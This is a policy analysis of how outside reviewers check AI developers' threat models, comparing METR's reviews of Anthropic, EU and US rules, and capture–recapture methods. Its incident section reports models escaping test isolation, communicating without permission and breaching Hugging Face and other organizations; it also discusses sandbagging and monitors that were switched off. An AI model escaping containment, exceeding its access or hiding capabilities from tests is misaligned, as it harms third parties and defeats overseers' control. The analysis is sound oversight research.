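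The four topics of Anthropic's policy shaped the second of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which had separate findings on the adequacy of information and on analytical rigor. METR thought Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The exchange resembles the one in which a developer revises a Security Target after a laboratory's observation report, but outsiders can read METR's objections, whereas observation reports and evaluation technical reports normally stay within the scheme.

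METR was more critical in May. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* begins its assessment: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." As with the sabotage report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report.

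That finding is about how well the report supports its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, just as a file server can be secure despite a poor rationale in its Security Target. The finding shows that a reviewer can publicly reject a developer's argument, but not that the reviewer found a missing threat.

Anthropic's policy names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI among the fields in which fast progress could be dangerous, but its evaluations focus for now on AI research. The policy gives three reasons: AI research probably suits the models' present strengths, it is easier to assess, and faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. A reviewer judging whether this threat model is realistic would want to know whether an AI model could speed up work on weapons before it could speed up work on AI, and checking that Anthropic ran the evaluations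 it promised would not answer that.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on quite different terms. For the section on misaligned AI, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but changed none of their conclusions.

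Much like an evaluator who applies ASE_SPD.1 with only the Security Target as evidence, these reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent. They would have needed other evidence to check whether the company had described its own practices accurately.

The section on automated research got a much deeper review. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

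Anthropic's policy defines this threshold in two ways, and the relevant one is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Roughly, this means that progress runs at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81.

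METR's investigation found that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

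The dispute involves both kinds of review because it concerns both whether the models crossed the threshold in Anthropic's own document and whether the risk was in fact low. METR had evidence on both questions, so it could answer them differently. An adherence review limited to procedure might have confirmed only that Anthropic had made a determination.

Anthropic also controls the wording of the threshold. Version 3.4 took effect a week before the date the review covers. It clarified that the threshold is not met if AI assistance only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that progress stays constant. The company explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define. That is a reasonable ground for revision, but a reviewer who applies only the current wording cannot say whether the old wording gave an earlier and more useful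 warning.

Under the policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion that it plausibly had does not by itself make the next review mandatory.

Redactions limited what the public could learn from the November work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic removed the most important evidence, which McCandlish called proprietary and useful to competitors. Readers therefore know that METR disagreed about the threshold but cannot check much of the reasoning.

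METR has also tested the safeguards themselves. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in March 2026, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, did the same for OpenAI's monitoring in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The exercises correspond to the penetration tests in a Common Criteria evaluation. Such tests can show that a safeguard is insufficient, but there is nothing to test if a threat has no safeguard.

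### What embedded evaluators are for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report any incidents, and help judge whether the models and the processes that train them are aligned.

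The opening words describe an adherence review. The rest allows more, since an evaluator who watches how a company trains its models may well notice a danger that the company's threat models omit. But that would be a by-product of the role, because the mandate does not include deciding whether the commitments cover the right threats.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the mandate in full and argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

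These objections concern who the reviewer is more than what it is asked to check. An independent, well-staffed auditor with legal powers would be harder to ignore, but if its task were to verify adherence, a developer with a short list of threats would still pass. METR's closeness to developers did not prevent it from publicly finding that an Anthropic report failed to support its conclusion.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator raised a similar concern about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and will fund its work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that there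 were no settled standards for access, reporting and funding. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, and Mother Jones reported that Anthropic would give six METR staff employee-like access.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation that widened the proposed remit of outside reviewers. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), evaluators with access to a company's internal operations would assess whether its safety practices and risk controls are adequate. Regulators could block a model's release, internal use or training if they judged the risks unacceptable.

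This moves the evaluator from checking adherence towards judging adequacy, and gives someone outside the company a power of refusal that no reviewer of a Risk Report has. But "adequate" is ambiguous in the same way as "complete" in Common Criteria, because controls can be adequate against every threat the company listed and useless against one it missed. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start to train or use a new frontier model, so every developer's list would include at least those subjects.

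### The European code's fixed list and open duty

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest in requiring developers to look for threats beyond a fixed list. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

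Like the threats in a Protection Profile, these four risks do not depend on the developer's judgement. A signatory also has to look for others. It lists possible risks to, for example, public health, safety and fundamental rights, using information about its own model and similar models and information from the authorities, and then decides which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could happen.

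Both duties fall on the developer. One of the two sources of outside checks is independent evaluators, who test the model for systemic risks unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. They mainly measure what the model can do, which helps in judging whether a scenario is realistic. They are not required to audit how the developer drew up its list.

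The European AI Office, which supervises the Act's rules for these models, receives the developer's safety framework and a report on each model, including a description of how the developer identified the risks. It can therefore see more of that process than a Common Criteria evaluator, who gets only the resulting list of threats. Officials could ask why a developer left out a risk that others report, but the strength of this check depends on whether they do.

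The code also names the two kinds of review separately, requiring signatories to periodically assess both the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. Signatories do this assessment themselves, so the clearest legal statement of the distinction in these regimes applies to self-review.

### American laws, bills and the White House accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that do not. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but the developer sets the scope of their reviews.

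The law does influence the list through its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, and a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may therefore fall outside the definition, although the European code would cover it as cyber offence. A developer could follow a framework built on the Californian definition and still leave this threat out.

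New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar model. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. As in California, the main legal question is whether the developer disclosed its framework and kept to it.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, so it matters what standard the auditor uses. If the auditor measures a developer against its own framework, the audit is an adherence review, and a developer with a narrow framework has fewer requirements to fail. An auditor who uses an outside standard can object to the framework itself. An annual audit is a stronger check than publication alone, but auditing every year does little to show whether the list of threats is complete.

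SB 813, a California bill of 2025, took the second approach. In its early form, the state would have recognised private bodies that set their own standards and certified developers against them, and certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits. Reviewers rather than developers would have chosen the risks to cover. Critics of Common Criteria would probably worry that developers could prefer the body with the shortest list of risks, as vendors could look for a lenient laboratory. AB 1405, another California bill of 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could discourage lenient auditing but would not determine which threats an audit covers.

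Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies committed to independent external auditors in a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Tom's Guide pointed out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. Under those terms, an auditor's work could range from checking paperwork to fully reviewing the threat models. Unless the company allows the full review, the auditor has to take its threat list as given, as evaluators do under Common Criteria.

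### Proposals to separate the two reviews

Several researchers have argued for assessing adherence and adequacy separately. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for grading a developer's framework from A to F. Its effectiveness criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if followed, and its adherence criteria concern whether the developer will follow it. A framework can therefore get a good grade on one and a bad grade on the other, which a single pass-or-fail verdict would hide.

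*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on whether companies adhere to their own frameworks. It covers who could carry out such reviews, what evidence reviewers could use and what they could publish, and it describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. Because reviewers with this narrow remit compare conduct with a written commitment, they are more likely to agree with one another, and the company can tell in advance what it has to do. Defenders of Common Criteria claim the same advantages for leaving completeness out.

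Adherence reviews have the same drawback as Common Criteria evaluations. A developer that writes many precise commitments gives the reviewer more to find fault with than one that writes a few vague ones. GovAI had a related worry about version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced some firm commitments with public goals. On balance, GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep, but it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An adherence review would not catch weakened commitments, because the reviewer would check the company against the new text.

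In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) wanted auditors both to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information. The evaluation needs a standard written by someone other than the developer. For threat lists, the four risks in the European code are a start, but a standard limited to those four would have the same weakness as a fixed profile.

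An adequacy review can also rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of a fixed standard, as METR's reviews do. Two competent reviewers may then disagree, and the company may dispute the result, as happened over the threshold in November. Such disagreements matter less when the reviewer publishes reasons and does not issue a certificate. Readers can then weigh the reviewer's objections, unless redactions have removed the evidence for them.

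The table compares the main regimes with Common Criteria on the five questions. "Open" means that a reviewer's remit allows the question but does not require it.

| Regime | Main test | Described | Traced to sufficient safeguards | Consistent | Realistic | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, Security Target with no profile | Adequacy for the listed threats | Yes | Yes | Obvious contradictions only | Rarely | No |
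| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Adequacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the reasoning | Yes, if the reviewer has evidence beyond the report | Open |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Adherence | Only that the report has threat models | No | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 remit | Adherence, with some assessment of models | No | Whether the promised safeguards exist | No | Open | Open |
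| Embedded evaluators, November 2026 proposal | Adequacy of practices and controls | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| EU code | Both, partly by self-assessment | Yes, through scenarios | Yes | Open to the AI Office | Yes, through model evaluations | Developer must search; AI Office can question the result |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Adherence and disclosure | Developer publishes its approach | Whether the developer follows its framework | No | No | Only as far as the legal definition of the risks |
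| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's yardstick | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Only with a yardstick from outside the developer |
| White House accord | Depends on the remit the company grants | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Open at most |

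## How a reviewer could test an AI threat model for missing threats

Most arrangements for reviewing AI developers allow an outside reviewer to ask whether a threat is missing, but their published terms do not explain how to find out. Reviewers can use at least four methods: write their own list of threats, derive threats from the harms to be avoided, ask which threats the developer rejected, and compare old threat lists with later events.

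### Writing a list before seeing the developer's

A reviewer who has already read the developer's list of threats will have trouble thinking of others. Reviewers should therefore write their own list and give a dated copy to someone outside the team before they open the developer's document. Any threat that appears only on the reviewers' list is a possible omission, and the developer has to explain whether it covered that threat under another name, rejected it or overlooked it.

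The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats are on neither. Biologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group and see how many are marked.

Suppose a developer lists 20 threats and the reviewers list 15, with 10 on both lists. The reviewers thought of half the developer's threats. If they were equally likely to think of any threat, their 15 are also about half of all the threats there are:

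20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different threats, so about 5 are missing from both.

| | On the reviewers' list | Not on the reviewers' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not on the developer's list | 5 | 5 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The formula can be biased when the counts are small. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5.

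The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same threat. One team might list "theft of the model", while the other lists theft by a spy and theft by an employee separately. If the reviewers find 8 matches instead of 10, the estimate is 37.5 threats, with about 10 on neither list. If they find 12, the estimate is 25, with 2 on neither list. Someone who wrote neither list should therefore decide which entries match.

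### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula works only if every threat is equally easy to think of and the two teams work independently. Neither is likely.

Suppose there are 40 threats, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of listing each obvious threat and a 10% chance of listing each obscure one. On average, each team lists 18 + 2 = 20 threats, and 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 16.4 threats are on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.4 threats, and the teams have found 23.6 between them. They would conclude that they had missed fewer than one threat, although they had missed more than 16.

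AI developers and their reviewers are likely to have this problem. They read much of the same research, and some know each other socially, as METR has disclosed about its own staff. Reviewers also know the developers' main categories before they start, because those are public. This makes the lists more alike without making them more complete. It would help to include people from outside the field, such as a hospital's head of security or an insurer, and to have everyone write a separate list.

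The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers are all biologists and the developer's team are all computer security experts, their lists will share few entries even if together they cover nearly everything. If the lists share no entries, the basic formula fails because it divides by zero.

### Tests in software inspection

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on a similar problem, estimating how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, so the researchers could check the estimates. They formed every possible smaller team from each document's six to eight inspectors. The estimates tended to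 be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of defects. They tried to correct this by grouping defects by how many inspectors had found them. According to Briand and colleagues, one way of grouping still gave estimates that were too low, and another gave ones that were too high.

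The estimate works better when used only to decide whether to keep looking. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, always with two inspectors and 30 defects, and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting the document again. Chapman's version of the estimate did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

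Their example shows why a wrong estimate can still give the right decision. Two inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, or 67%, and their organization wants at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low gives a total of 24 defects, so the inspectors seem to have found 83%, and the document passes either way.

This is less reassuring for threats that both teams find obscure. In the example with 40 threats, the teams found 59% but would estimate that they had found 97%. El-Emam and Laitenberger used targets of 57% and 70%. The teams would stop under either target, which would be right for the first but too early for the second. A low estimate of missing threats is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, but a high one is a good reason to keep looking, unless the teams specialised in different subjects.

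None of these studies involved threat lists. Threats are harder to count than defects in a finished document, because the number of defects is fixed but a developer can add threats by making its model more capable. The method also counts every threat equally, so five missing threats could all be trivial or could include the worst one.

Reviewers can also test how well they notice missing threats. In 1972 Mills, a software engineer, suggested planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. For a threat model, someone could remove ten known threats from a copy of the developer's list and give the copy to a second team. If that team notices three, it would probably notice less than 30% of the threats that are really missing, because a threat that someone has already thought of is easier to think of again. Briand and colleagues report a similar criticism of planted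 defects, which testers found much easier to detect than natural ones.

### Working from harms and attack steps

Reviewers can start from the harms that the developer wants to prevent and work backwards to the threats that could cause them, instead of asking people what threats come to mind. ISO/IEC's threat trees do this, and so does Google DeepMind when it derives the capabilities that a severe harm would require.

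A grid like the one for the file server is a simple way to start. One dimension could come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. The reviewer could combine these three stages with:

- **Agents:** an outsider, an employee, a customer who makes a mistake, and the AI system itself.
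- **Victims:** the developer, its customers, and third parties.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Customers have no access in the first two stages, which removes 6 and leaves 30. For each remaining combination, the developer should be able to point to a scenario and its safeguards, or explain why the combination needs none.

The reviewer can then trace the steps that lead to the harm in each scenario. For each safeguard along the way, the reviewer can ask what happens if it is absent, acts when it should not, acts too late, or stops too soon. These four questions come from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. For example, a monitor that alerts engineers when a model misbehaves might not cover every type of test, might raise so many false alarms that engineers ignore it, might alert them after the damage, or might stay off after a restart.

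This method can find threats that both teams consider obscure, because they have to look at combinations in the grid that they would not have thought of. But it can find only threats that fit the grid's dimensions. A grid that lists only people as agents has no place for an AI system that causes harm by itself, and one that treats the system as a single agent does not prompt anyone to ask what many copies could do together. The method also needs information that a threat model may not contain, such as which tests the company runs without its usual safeguards. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can fill in the grid but may not notice that a safeguard is absent at one stage.

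### Asking for the threats that the developer rejected

ISO/IEC's guide to writing Security Targets recommends that writers record the threats they considered and decided not to address. An AI developer could publish a similar list or give it to reviewers in confidence. For each decision, the list would give the reason, who made it, and what evidence would change it.

OpenAI has done part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk has to meet all five of the company's criteria to count, so OpenAI could justify each exclusion by naming the criterion that the risk fails. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also names some exclusions. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It put five other subjects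 in a research group because they did not yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy;
- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms;
- autonomous replication and adaptation;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological risks.

A reader can disagree with any of these decisions, but when a threat is absent there is no stated decision to disagree with. For instance, a reviewer could ask what evidence would move "undermining safeguards" into the main group and who is looking for that evidence.

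An exclusion list also improves the comparison of independent lists. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had considered and rejected 3 of the 5 threats that only the reviewers listed, and no others. The developer would then have thought of 23 threats, 13 of them also on the reviewers' list. The estimated total falls to 23 × 15 / 13, or about 26.5, which leaves fewer than 2 threats that neither side thought of. The reviewers can concentrate on the 2 threats the developer overlooked and on whether its reasons for rejecting the other 3 are good.

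A list of rejected threats leaves out any threat the developer never thought of. The developer can also pad the list with far-fetched threats to look thorough. It may be reluctant to write an honest list, because a record that it knew of a danger and chose not to act could be used against it in court after an accident. Some entries could also show attackers where there are no defences, so reviewers may need to see more of the list than the public does.

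### Comparing the list with later events

When something goes wrong, a reviewer can check whether the version of the threat model from before the event covered what happened. The reviewer should set the rules for a match in advance, because people who know the outcome tend to read it into vague entries such as "misuse of AI", which would match almost anything. A reasonable rule is that an entry matches only if it identifies who or what caused the harm, the kind of harm and the setting.

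If a threat matches, the reviewer can then check whether the developer had safeguards against it in that setting. If it did not, the list may have been complete but the safeguards insufficient, as with the certified products whose evaluators missed an attack.

This test relies least on anyone's imagination, but it comes after the harm, so it is unsuitable for catastrophes and most useful for near misses and smaller incidents. It also works only for events that the developer discovers and discloses.

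### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened during internal tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. The models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated with one another without permission, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No human directed them. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

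Anthropic disclosed later that month that its own models had breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organizations were breached.

The published frameworks of the two companies covered these scenarios only in part:

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the misconfigured evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Was this kind of harm on the main list? | Yes, cybersecurity was a tracked category | No separate entry for cyberattacks |
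| Was the AI system listed as a possible cause? | Partly, since undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy were subjects for research | Yes, if misaligned, but the fault may have been in the test |
| Was the setting listed? | Internal deployment was, but internal tests less clearly | Not clearly |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the main document in force. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the framework came out, welcomed its prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also pointed out that cyber capability was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. So OpenAI had listed the main elements of the July attack and connected two of them, but the framework's categories did not clearly describe a model that attacks an outside company during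 the tests meant to measure how dangerous it is.

The lack of safeguards in that setting seems to have mattered more than the wording. OpenAI said it had not extended the protections on its released products to all internal evaluations. It did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In effect, OpenAI relied on the assumption that the isolated test environment would hold, much as the file-server company relied on a locked room. In November, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

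A reviewer using the grid might have caught this by asking what protected third parties from the AI system during research. Isolation was the only safeguard, so the reviewer would then have asked what would happen if it failed. But the reviewer would have needed to know that the monitors were off, which the published framework alone would not have shown.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect three weeks before the disclosure, lists a misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. But if a model attacked a real organization because someone had set up the test wrongly, that is better described as an accident, and none of the four capabilities in the policy clearly covers such an accident. The policy is meant for catastrophic risks, though, and these breaches were far from catastrophic. Some of the evaluations also dated from April, before version 3.4.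 A reviewer could still test the claim in Anthropic's August Risk Report that its threat modelling is sufficient by asking which threat model covers the breaches.

Both incidents fall in the same part of the grid, where the AI system harms third parties during research. Neither company had clearly described that scenario, so comparing their lists would not have revealed it. Shared omissions like this make capture–recapture estimates too low. However, two incidents are a small sample, and companies disclose only the incidents they choose to or cannot hide.

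OpenAI also had information that could have improved its threat model before July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, a model first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such behaviour late that month. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit new laws. The people who wrote it probably did not know about the behaviour, since OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand what it meant. Comparing a threat list with events works much better if whoever keeps the list hears about near misses inside the company.

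Outside reviewers depend on the developer for such facts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI's account still left some things undisclosed, even though METR and Redwood Research had published an independent investigation the same day.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in response to the breach and because its next model, Astra, had come close to a critical level of cyber capability. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

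### A product that changes

The methods above draw on Common Criteria and software engineering, but AI systems differ from certified products in ways that affect how well these methods apply to them.

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. According to Patel, when the developer issues a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version behind, or keep running software with a known weakness. If the developer releases new versions every week, an evaluation that takes months will certify an outdated version.

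This problem is worse for AI because a new version can bring new threats. A faster file server faces much the same threats as the old one, but a more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessor could not. A threat list that was complete when reviewers approved it may therefore no longer be complete. The model behind most of the July attack was never a product, so an evaluation of finished products would not have included it.

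Reviewers can review the threat list at several points, such as before large training runs and before wider internal use. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Reviewers could check the threat list again at each stage, if their remit includes it.

Patel notes that evaluators can check a claim such as a list of encryption methods one entry at a time, but nobody can list the learned behaviour of a machine-learning component. Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should assert. Reviewers who find a missing threat may therefore add it to the threat model without knowing how to test whether the countermeasure is sufficient.

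### When the system is also the attacker

In a typical Common Criteria evaluation, the product protects assets from threat agents outside it. An AI system can be the product, an asset worth stealing and a threat agent at once.

The standard does not allow assumptions about the product itself. If the AI model is inside the boundary of the evaluated product, the developer cannot assume that the model is well behaved, as the file-server company assumed of its administrators. The developer would have to claim that it is and let evaluators test the claim. But a developer could draw the boundary around the monitoring software and put the model in the environment. The model's good behaviour would then be an acceptable assumption, and reviewers could pass the safeguards without checking whether they would stop a model that tried to get around them.

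Testing the claim is also harder than testing a file server, because a model might recognize a test and deliberately hide what it can do. OpenAI lists this behavior, called sandbagging, among its research subjects. If a model did this, test results would be least reliable for the threats in which the model is the agent.

The standard's scores for attacks are based on human effort. An attack that would take an expert months might score close to 0 and count as easy if many copies of a capable model can do it in a day. Products would then have to resist attacks on nearly every weakness, and the five levels of analysis would no longer differ much.

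AI threat models also have no accredited laboratories or government schemes, and no catalogue of profiles beyond partial equivalents such as the four risks in the European code. A Common Criteria evaluator knows what to examine and which authority will read the report. An AI reviewer who applied all four methods would have to persuade the developer to cooperate with most of them, and nobody has agreed how many missing threats would be too many. However, the deletion result from the file server does not depend on any of these arrangements, and it holds for any review that checks only what the developer has listed.

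### ISO's work on evaluating AI

The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 15408 has started to extend the standard to AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), sent to the Common Criteria users' forum after a meeting in Nuremberg in March, describes four related projects:

| Project | Aim | Stage in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25240 | Explore how the standard and its methodology could apply to AI, including AI-specific threats and objectives | Preliminary; began in April 2024 |
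| 26160 | Add guidance for evaluating AI functions | New project |
| 25959 | Define a table of attack potential for image recognition based on deep learning | Working draft |
| 25543 | Study products that do not fit the present idea of a Target of Evaluation, including cloud services and AI | Preliminary; extended by six months |

Project 25240 led to the projects on guidance and attack potential. The guidance is the most relevant to threat lists. According to ISO/IEC, it will contain notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work units to AI, and a new class of functional requirements is under consideration. The guidance project reached the registration stage on 3 February 2026, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June, near the start of a process that takes years.

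A note on the work units for the security problem definition could prompt evaluators to consider threats particular to AI, such as a model that behaves differently during tests. The published summary does not mention which work units the notes will cover. New functional requirements would help developers describe their safeguards better, but developers could still leave out threats as long as the problem definition remains axiomatic.

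The table of attack potential is for face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance, though others may use it too. Judging by its title, it would help evaluators score attacks on such systems but would not cover attacks that an AI system carries out.

Project 25543 could matter more to the developers of the most capable models, because it may lead to a new definition of the Target of Evaluation. If the definition included systems that a company runs only internally, evaluators could examine a research model like the one behind the July attack. The group asked for contributions because the study will affect the standard's next revision. It planned to meet again in September or October 2026.
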